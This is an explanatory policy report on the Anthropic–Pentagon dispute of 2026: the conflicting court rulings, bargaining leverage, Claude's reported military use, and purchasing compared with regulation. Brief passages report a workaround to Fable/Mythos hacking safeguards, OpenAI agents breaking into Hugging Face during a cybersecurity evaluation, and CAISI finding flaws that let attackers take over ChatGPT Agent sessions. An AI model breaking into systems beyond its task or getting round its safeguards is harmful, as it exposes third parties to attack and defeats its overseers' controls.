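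In 2018 Congress replaced "adversary", the word it had used in 2010, with the broader "any person", and an honest supplier's product may fail a soldier as badly as a saboteur's. The majority can cite both points in reply to Henderson, whose argument was about which acts count as a risk. But the change to "any person" concerns who may create one.

The majority's reasoning has another gap. The term that the Pentagon called essential would have removed two limits from a usage policy, but only training, not the policy, affects how Claude works. The court therefore had to suppose that a company so attached to its limits might train them into future models. That is possible, but Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial version, and in Lin's court the government had no evidence that the company had ever tried to interfere with military work.

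### Where the two rulings conflict

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and actions reviewed | Section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's boycott | Section 4713 exclusion |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Record | Michael's memorandum, his later declarations, official posts, emails and Anthropic's technical evidence | Michael's memorandum, the Pentagon's March 19 materials, Anthropic's response and the refusal to reconsider |
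| Pentagon's motive | To punish public criticism; the security reasons appeared to be a pretext | To exclude a company that refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Effect | Strikes down the designation and the boycott; bars agencies from carrying out the president's order | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |

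The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition, so a supplier can be a risk under one law and not the other. The important legal disagreement is between Katsas and Henderson over the word "manipulate". Congress sent all such cases to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court will hear one. Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change how the word is interpreted in them.

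The courts' disagreement over motive is mainly about facts. Both looked at the same officials, the same week and the same memorandum, but Lin saw retaliation and the D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute. Each court may have given a reasonable account of the measures it was reviewing. Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, and anger at the company's public statements probably explains why officials went much further than that.

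Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about notice partly on the facts and partly on the law. Lin saw no emergency, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly. Lin relied on the Hesai decision, which came from the D.C. Circuit itself. On August 19, the day after Hesai came out, Anthropic sent the appeals judges a newly decided case, almost certainly Hesai, but it did not change the result.

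### What remains in force

The Section 4713 exclusion is still in force. It bars the military from using Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that it also applies to defense contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work. Contractors may use Claude for everything else. Lin's ruling blocks the president's order, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation, so civilian agencies may buy Claude again.

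On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Such requests rarely succeed, and by mid-November the court had not announced a decision. If it refuses, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Bot Mutiny reports that *WIRED* expected both rulings to face years of appeals.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit has now ruled, but no Ninth Circuit decision is publicly known. The March injunction was temporary, and Lin's final ruling in August has replaced it. To bring back the broader sanctions, the government would have to overturn the August ruling as well. It could then cite the D.C. Circuit's finding that the Pentagon acted over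 a contract term.

### What a developer risks by refusing

Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can cancel the contract of a developer that refuses one of its terms and deny it future contracts. The developer should still be able to sell to civilian agencies and private customers, including defense contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It should also get a warning and a chance to respond before the Pentagon officially labels it a security risk, unless there is a real emergency.

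Much of this protection depends on evidence of motive. Hegseth and Trump made Anthropic's case easier by explaining their anger on social media. If a more careful official canceled the contract and cited only the refused clause, the developer would find retaliation very hard to prove. A developer that refuses in private to avoid provoking anyone may have no speech to base a claim on.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows a much heavier penalty. The Pentagon can exclude a developer from nearly all its technology purchases and from the work its contractors do for it, without prior notice if it claims urgency. It can do this even if the developer was honest about the restrictions and sabotaged nothing, since training a model to refuse military tasks may be enough. A civilian department could do the same with its own purchases.

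A developer in that position can sue, but the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case. By then the military had moved most of its classified AI work to other models, and a win would not have brought that work back.

In its next dispute with a developer, the Pentagon can now reduce its legal risk by relying on Section 4713, citing the contract term the developer refused as its reason, sending its evidence soon afterwards and leaving the developer's private customers alone. It could do this even to a developer without a Pentagon contract, because an exclusion under Section 4713 also applies to contractors that build the developer's model into products for the military.

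## What the developers could withhold in return

The Pentagon's power to exclude a developer gives it less leverage if the military badly needs that developer's model. In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, and nothing could replace it within a week. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off, but it could withhold the next version or the engineers who helped the military use the model. The Pentagon would then have had to rely on an aging model until a rival's was ready.

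### Each side's best alternative

A negotiator's strength depends largely on what happens if the talks fail. The better a side's alternative to a deal, the less it loses by turning down an offer and the less pressure it is under to accept terms it dislikes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is worth $1 billion a year to the Pentagon. If no other developer will sell, losing the model costs $1 billion a year, and the Pentagon should tolerate very annoying restrictions to keep it. If a rival will supply a model worth $900 million a year on the Pentagon's terms, and switching to it would cost $150 million once, losing the first model costs $250 million in the first year and $100 million a year after that. If the rival catches up, the yearly loss disappears.

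The size of the contract hardly affects a developer's leverage. A bigger contract makes a developer somewhat keener to sign, but a willing rival can supply most of what the developer could threaten to withhold. A third supplier helps the Pentagon further by keeping the second from making the same demands as the first. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, seems to have reasoned this way. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wanted every developer on the "same exact terms because I need redundancy". He did not quite get that, since OpenAI's published terms differ from those the press has reported for Google.

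Anthropic could have done very well without a deal if the Pentagon had only canceled the contract, which was worth very little next to the company's revenue. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, says in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the right response was "to just cancel the contract and walk away". He may be right about the law and good government, but cancellation would have been a weak threat. The wider sanctions put real pressure on Anthropic because they made going without a deal much worse. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, are also defense contractors, so Hegseth's boycott could have forced them to choose between the company and the military. When the California court suspended the boycott in March, Anthropic regained much of its ability to do without a deal.

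### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The reported use of Claude in combat is the main evidence that the Pentagon depended on it, but much of the detail comes from unnamed sources.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told the outlet that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's use in a way that implied disapproval, because people were shot during the raid. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon and had talked to its partners only about routine technical matters.

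Michael later came close to confirming that the military had used Claude in the raid. On a podcast in March, he described Anthropic's question about it and said he worried that a guardrail or refusal might stop the software in "the next fight like this one". Neither his account nor Axios's explains what Claude did in Venezuela.

More is on the record about Iran. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, acknowledged in March that his company was still using Claude, and Michael said the Pentagon could not "just rip out" the technology, according to Parameter. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said on March 11 that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", but he did not name Claude in the remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

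The Wall Street Journal reported that Cooper's command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The command did so hours after President Trump had told agencies to stop using Claude.

Defense One (2026) cautioned in March that such reports can mislead, because Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. In the worst incident of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people (Defense One's figure) at a girls' school in Minab. A Pentagon logistics programmer told a local news outlet that the department had tied a "Claude-based system" into many operational decisions, but that does not show that Claude helped choose the school. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection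 with the strike, and that such a use would not have violated the company's two restrictions.

The Pentagon didn't clearly know how much it depended on Anthropic's tools either. Defense One (2026) wrote in February that the Pentagon was reportedly asking its commands how much they used them. Both sides were therefore bargaining without knowing how much losing the tools would affect the military.

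### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

Officials thought they needed Claude a good deal. One conceded to Axios in February that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government work. Some of Anthropic's lead came from its service to customers rather than from Claude itself, and a competitor can copy that in months. A defense official told Defense One that Anthropic's tools had been the easiest to deploy, and Michael said that rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside large customers.

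The six-month phase-out is better evidence, because the government had strong reasons to make it shorter. It kept using Claude through a war even though it had just called Anthropic an unacceptable risk.

Michael told Hegseth he was worried about the next fight, and later called this a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's whole leadership. He then contacted OpenAI, brought in xAI and began trying to get Google's models onto classified networks.

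Anthropic's leverage began to shrink almost as soon as the Pentagon noticed it. A customer has no reason to make concessions until it knows it is dependent, and then it will usually start looking for a second supplier. By mid-February, Axios reported, the Pentagon was negotiating with all three rivals about classified work, and one of them had agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

The fear of losing Claude in a crisis predated the raid. In early December, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). This was probably the conversation in which, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the military would have to call the company for an exception. CBS News reported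 that on the eve of the February deadline, Michael insisted that "no company is going to take out any software" the department was using.

Anthropic is not known to have threatened to cut off the military's access to its models. Amodei kept offering to help the military move to another vendor, and Fortune reported that he was still talking about a "smooth transition" after the formal designation. In doing so, he gave up the most frightening threat a supplier can make. Carrying it out would have been terrible for Anthropic, since cutting off soldiers in wartime would have confirmed what Hegseth said about the company, and Trump had promised criminal consequences for being unhelpful. But without that threat, Anthropic could impose only the cost and delay of switching on the Pentagon, and its offer of help reduced both.

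### Whether the military's work suffered

Users inside the department expected a difficult switch. Some told Capacity that replacing Claude across their existing work could take up to 18 months, but the Pentagon stopped using it after about seven months.

In March, staff and contractors told Air Force Times (2026) that Claude was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Circlo, in a rewrite of a Reuters report, adds that some analysis of large datasets was being done in Microsoft Excel again, and that programmers resented losing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These users wanted to keep Claude, which may have biased their complaints, but going back to spreadsheets is clearly a loss of productivity.

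By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Michael said the transition had "been great", but another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

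The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. Claude would have had the same limits there. Nobody has published a comparison of the military's work before and after the switch. The evidence is scattered, but my best guess is that some offices lost a few months of productivity, with no known damage to operations, and the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept that.

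### Why the other developers did not hold out

Anthropic's refusal would have hurt the Pentagon far more if OpenAI and Google had refused as well. Instead, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By then, Axios reports, three of Anthropic's rivals had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for unclassified Pentagon work.

This is a collective-action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose every developer would prefer that none of them help with mass surveillance. If its rivals refuse, a developer that signs gets nearly all of the military's business. If a rival signs, a developer that refuses loses that business without preventing the surveillance, and since February 27 it also risks the same treatment as Anthropic. Each developer does better by signing in both cases, so all of them sign.

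The Pentagon also needed only one developer to give way. If three rivals each had a 50% chance of refusing, and decided independently, all three would refuse only one time in eight.

xAI would not have joined a united front because it had no general restriction on military work to defend. It was presumably the company that had already accepted the Pentagon's terms by mid-February. Still, a joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have left the Pentagon relying on Grok alone, the same dependence on one vendor that had alarmed Michael. The Pentagon would also have found it very awkward to declare three of the country's leading developers security risks in the same week. OpenAI's decision therefore probably mattered more than xAI's.

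OpenAI had a fair argument for signing. It obtained some limits of its own, and if it had refused, the Pentagon might have gone to a company that asked for none. But any developer can make the same argument about its competitors, which makes it hard for any of them to refuse. The obvious remedy is for the companies to promise to refuse together, but that could break antitrust law.

Technology companies acted together at less risk to themselves when four of their trade associations backed Anthropic in the Washington case. A member could object to the government's methods through its association without being named. The associations' support helped Anthropic argue against the punishment but did nothing to stop other developers from taking its place.

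### What employees could do

Employees of rival developers supported Anthropic more openly than their employers did. The OpenAI and Google staff and others who signed a court brief supporting it did so as individuals. They risked less than a company would, because the Pentagon can't exclude a person from its supply chain. They also had less to withhold, because signing a brief does not stop their employers from selling their models.

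Employees can withhold their labor, as Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, did when she resigned on March 7. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. Four days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that even if they approved of one military operation and not another, "You don't get to weigh in on that." The remark comes from a partial transcript reviewed by CNBC and quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*.

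After Google's classified deal in April, scientists at its DeepMind laboratory demanded that the company reject military work, according to Live in the Future, a site of uncertain reliability. Google kept the deal, and no protest on the scale of the 2018 Maven protest followed.

Staff may have had more influence at Anthropic. Axios reported that engineers there were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. If Amodei had dropped the last two restrictions, he might have lost people who are much harder to replace than a $200 million contract. This risk would have made it easier for him to refuse, but it put no pressure on the companies that were ready to sign.

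### Mythos gives Anthropic something new to offer

Less than six weeks after the exclusion, Anthropic again had something the government wanted. On April 7, it announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and a program to use it for defending software.

Anthropic's evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that the company briefed senior officials from several agencies before releasing Mythos, then extended access to government partners and committed free resources to national-security customers. It also covers the April talks with the White House. But the use of Mythos by the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA is known only from news reports, which also said that the White House budget office was setting up rules for agencies to use the model.

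The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are right, one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was under orders to remove the company's products. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a May 1 interview Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" and said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk.

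The two positions are easier to reconcile as bargaining than as a security judgment. OpenAI or xAI could take over Claude's work in Maven, so the Pentagon could do without Claude. Officials apparently saw no equally good substitute for Mythos in finding software flaws, and they kept talking to Anthropic even though Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again. But Anthropic is not known to have made access to Mythos depend on lifting the designation. It may have thought that withholding a defensive tool would be wrong or would look like the blackmail Hegseth had accused it of.

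Mythos also exposed Anthropic to pressure through export controls. Techdirt's *Dario Amodei stories* reports that on June 12 the company temporarily shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the administration restricted their export. Someone had found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had alerted the government. The Commerce Department runs most export controls, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have been referring to this episode when he told Axios in September that Anthropic was "back on the right side". That would explain why his remark changed nothing at the Pentagon.

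By October the Pentagon could do without any single developer more easily than in February. Michael expects the lead to change hands monthly or even weekly, so Anthropic may well have the best model again at some point. Even then, if Anthropic refused to sell, the Pentagon would lose only that model's advantage over the next best. Maven can also fall back on open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw once the military has a copy.

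Anthropic can also manage without the Pentagon, but it has a new reason to settle the dispute. *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the prospectus for its planned public share sale listed its conflicts with the government as a possible source of wider disruption to its business. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). No new contract talks with the Pentagon are publicly known. In any such talks, the Pentagon can offer to remove a designation that worries investors, which may be worth far more to Anthropic than another $200 million agreement.

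## Military purchasing compared with regulation as a means of state control

Two weeks after Hegseth excluded Anthropic, *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) described the Pentagon as "turning procurement into policy". The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, so companies that want its business may treat its contract terms as rules and apply them well beyond military systems. Congress had passed no frontier AI law with comparable influence.

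The law firm Jones Walker wrote that the government had attempted what was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history, using a 72-hour ultimatum and a blacklist instead of a statute or formal rule.

Axios was writing in March 2026, before the government had tried much else. By December the Commerce Department had forced two models off the market, California had sued OpenAI, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire safety auditors. These events make it possible to compare the effects of purchasing with those of regulation, which here means rules and orders that bind a company whether or not it sells anything to the government.

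### Terms of use and model refusals

Military purchasers have succeeded most clearly in changing developers' terms of use. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted some form of "any lawful use", and Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions that the Pentagon disliked but refused to drop the last two. No regulator is publicly known to have made a developer change what the military may do with its model, and it is unclear which US regulator could have tried.

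*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes OpenAI's tighter surveillance language of March 2 to a public backlash, not to any legal review. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI had helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI could lose far more revenue from private customers than it could earn from the Pentagon.

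Purchasers have pushed AI developers to make their models refuse less, while regulators have pushed them to make their models refuse more. Purchasers got a version of Claude that refuses less and, reportedly, a say over Google's filters. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic had added safeguards. The government had worried that people could get around Fable's limits on finding software flaws, so the safeguards presumably made the model less willing, or less able, to help with hacking.

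### Conditions on civilian purchases

Civilian agencies have also attached conditions to what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That December the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. The order resembles regulation because it sets standards for how a model should behave if a company wants to sell it to the government, although Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, groups it with orders that mostly concerned deregulation and state AI laws.

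A condition of this kind could affect the models the public uses as well as the government's. A developer can easily write a separate contract for each customer, but training a separate model is expensive, and few companies would do it for agencies paying $1 each. Making the ordinary model acceptable to every customer would be cheaper.

There is little evidence that this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models in the fall of 2025, and the order may have encouraged them. But they also had millions of conservative users to keep, and Anthropic was already working on the problem before the order. No developer has said that it retrained a model to comply.

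The General Services Administration (GSA) then proposed a contract clause closer to the Pentagon's demand. According to Tillipman, it would extend the "any lawful" government purpose standard to civilian purchases and prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause was still a draft when she wrote in March 2026.

The GSA wording covers built-in refusals as well as usage policies, so it would have given the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a good reason to complain when Claude refused some of its prompts. But no federal law requires a model to refuse help with dangerous biology, so nearly every safety refusal is "discretionary" in that the developer chose it. Without regulation, a purchaser can treat a sensible precaution as an arbitrary choice by the supplier. If Congress required certain safeguards,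 developers could answer that the law barred them from removing those refusals.

The draft supports Axios' prediction that military terms would spread, at least to other parts of the government. They have not obviously spread to public users. OpenAI's ordinary usage policy still prohibited weapons work in November 2026, nine months after the company accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for the Pentagon.

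### Security practice and outside testing

The government's security approvals are probably the best example of how purchasing can make a developer more careful. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its approval, which it is unlikely to have done for other customers. It is unclear whether the extra care extends to the models everyone else uses.

Outside purchasing, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary tests. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued the work. CAISI has no power to block a model, but its tests have led to at least one fix. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer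 on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI had good reason to fix the problems, so the case is weak evidence of whether CAISI could make a company do something it disliked. The state laws are mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

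Anthropic published a plan written for the California law shortly before it took effect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had similar policies, so the law mostly made voluntary commitments binding. This has changed what developers do only modestly so far, but it may matter more when a company finds its own plan inconvenient.

In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had also sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made an attack by its agents foreseeable. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. California didn't need a contract with OpenAI to sue it. The suit is too recent to have changed anything, but a court could eventually order changes or damages that no purchaser could impose.

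### Taking a model off the market

The strongest example of state control over a release came from export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States (Fortune, 2026), including Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that night (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

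The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier US use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic complied, but it called the problem with its safeguards narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the controls were being relaxed after two weeks of work with the company to ensure what he called Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Customers regained access to Fable on July 1.

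The Commerce Department got Anthropic to make an unwanted change in its conduct within hours, after the Pentagon had failed to do so in months. This was partly because Commerce asked for more safeguards, which Anthropic could accept without giving up any principle, while the Pentagon asked it to abandon two limits that it had defended in public. Anthropic could also legally refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose a customer, whereas ignoring an export control is an offense. The June order also stopped Anthropic from selling its best models to anyone, which would soon have cost it more than the Pentagon's $200 million agreement was worth.

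No purchaser has delayed a model's release in this way, as far as is publicly known. A purchaser can decline to buy a new model or test it slowly, but the company can still sell it to other customers.

### The White House's voluntary arrangements

Ten days before the ban, the president had ordered a much milder measure. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for vetting the most capable models. A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order stated that nothing in its section on the framework authorized mandatory licensing of model releases.

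An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut "the AI industry's latest victory". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order mainly as a continuation of the federal government's reliance on voluntary tests and partnerships. It also warns that participating companies might face harder questions about their models' design, training data and test results.

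After June 12, however, developers had reason to doubt how voluntary this was. A company that released a powerful model without the government's approval might face an export ban. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan reports. Leading developers agreed to the framework when they met officials at the White House on August 4, according to Fortune (2026). The administration refused to publish it and would share the details only with a select group of companies, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

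On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (or its owner SpaceX, in later accounts) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the companies promised protections against models entering systems they were not supposed to, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

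The accord had no deadlines until December. Each company has now agreed that by December 31 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. These promises are more specific than any safety request the Pentagon is known to have made. But they remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

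Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, is also a vice chair of the task force that set the deadlines, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The same officials can therefore be both a developer's customers and something close to its regulators. An executive who wants to dispute an audit with Michael must also consider the company's contracts.

The prospect of federal contracts probably affects how developers behave, though this would be almost impossible to prove. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), a Defense One article from August, reports that companies were pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. This hints that the hope of government business was, for once, pushing developers toward more safety. Lawmakers complained that the government's strategy was "ad-hoc", a fair complaint because the public could see neither the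 rules nor what the companies got in return for accepting them.

### Internal models and developers that don't sell to the government

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone else sees it, or never release it. Purchasers have little influence over such a model because it is not yet for sale. In its 2025 agreements, the Pentagon asked developers to forecast the risks of their next models, but a forecast doesn't limit what a developer does with those models.

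California's law goes a little further by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries give officials some information about models they can't see, but the requirement doesn't let officials stop a company from using one. Nobody has shown that a developer changed its internal use because of the law.

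Purchasers also have nothing to take away from a developer that doesn't want government business. The prospect of sales can still attract such a company, as it may have attracted Meta, and the Pentagon can use Section 4713 to keep its model out of contractors' work. But a developer that sells only to consumers could ignore both. Export controls would still apply to it, and so would California's law, which depends on revenue and the computing power used in training.

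| What the state might change | What purchasers have changed since 2024 | What regulators have changed since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted lawful-use terms; Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two | No known case |
| Model refusals | Claude Gov refuses less | Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 |
| Security practice | Clearances and cloud approvals for government versions | OpenAI fixed flaws that CAISI found in voluntary tests |
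| Training decisions | A special government version of Claude; no known change to public models | No known case |
| Release of new models | No known case | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks |
| Models kept for internal use | No known case | Reports to California; no known change in use |
| Developers that don't sell to the government | Some attraction, as with Meta, but no direct hold | State laws and export controls apply |

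Military purchasers have mostly changed what the government may do with a model, while regulators have had more effect on what reaches the public. Neither has had much visible effect on how developers train the models they sell to everyone. The regulators' record depends heavily on the Fable episode, in which officials used export controls, which Congress had not written for judging AI safety. If a court later rules that export controls can't be used this way, regulation will look much less effective.

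### Why purchasing loosened rules more than it tightened them

The Pentagon never got Anthropic to give up its two limits, and critics can fairly call that a failure of leverage. But a buyer that wants fewer restrictions needs only one good supplier to agree, so replacing Anthropic served the Pentagon nearly as well as persuading it would have.

Military contracts are a poor way for a government to prevent a harm that any one developer could cause. If five developers can each build a model that helps people make a biological weapon, it isn't enough for four of them to be careful, and refusing to buy from the fifth won't stop it from selling to others. Safety rules have to bind the least willing company, and a contract can't bind a company that refuses to sign it. This would be true under any administration, however strongly it cared about safety.

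Purchasing can still raise standards among companies that want the business. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment and to take active steps toward equal opportunity. The order generally covered a contractor's whole workforce, so it changed conduct well beyond government work. The Pentagon could similarly require every AI supplier to accept outside audits. Its contract terms loosened because Hegseth chose to ask for fewer restrictions, and a successor could ask for more.

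Such conditions last only as long as officials want them. President Trump revoked the same order in January 2025, after almost 60 years, without needing a vote in Congress.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman, associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, uses the term "regulation by contract" for the present arrangement, in which the rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual companies rather than from statutes. She objects partly on democratic grounds. Congress debates laws in public and anyone can read them, whereas the Pentagon and OpenAI settled their wording on domestic surveillance in private over a few days, and Sam Altman then announced a revision on social media. The agreement binds nobody else, so the next developer may get different terms.

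She also doubts that the contracts would work in a crisis. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees with the government must usually keep performing and seek compensation later. If OpenAI believed that the Pentagon was using its model to follow American protesters, a payment two years later would not help the protesters. Many of the AI deals are probably other transaction agreements, which fall outside the normal law on contract disputes, so the company would have only the remedies it had negotiated. Ending the contract would stop future use, but the surveillance would already have happened.

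Tillipman thinks technical safeguards could work better because they can block a use as it occurs. But she notes that OpenAI's agreement doesn't settle what happens if its filters block something lawful. OpenAI seems to be relying more on the appeal of its models than on its rights. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

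The administration is removing many of the standard federal purchasing rules that are not in statute. A company with a weak contract could once fall back on some of those rules. As they disappear, a company's protections depend more on the contract it negotiates, and a small developer will get worse terms than Google.

None of this means the government should have to buy whatever a developer offers. Even *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), the think tank Chatham House's criticism of Hegseth, accepts that a buyer can go elsewhere. Lawfare asks people who sided with Anthropic to consider a future president who wants to drop xAI because it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most of them would want that president to be free to do so.

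The asylum example is persuasive, and it also helps show what purchasing can and cannot control. Dropping xAI would let the president run the asylum system with a different model. It would not settle whether AI should help decide asylum cases, or prevent a later president from reversing the choice. Similarly, for autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon's choice of supplier determined which company would help but did not change the underlying rules.

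### Bills before Congress

Congress could settle those rules, but it has been slow. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By early December, three bills had proposed a regulator for frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would place it in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

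The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Its current version sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July, and that it would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill without him.

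Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Even if they are right, a statute would add published criteria and a decision that developers could challenge. By contrast, Anthropic said the directive it received in June came without detailed written support.

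The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over a company's internal work. Government evaluators would work inside developers and test models before both internal and external use. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources it uses to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research. No purchaser has asked for anything comparable. Buyers usually want better models sooner, as Hegseth's 30-day target for new models illustrates.

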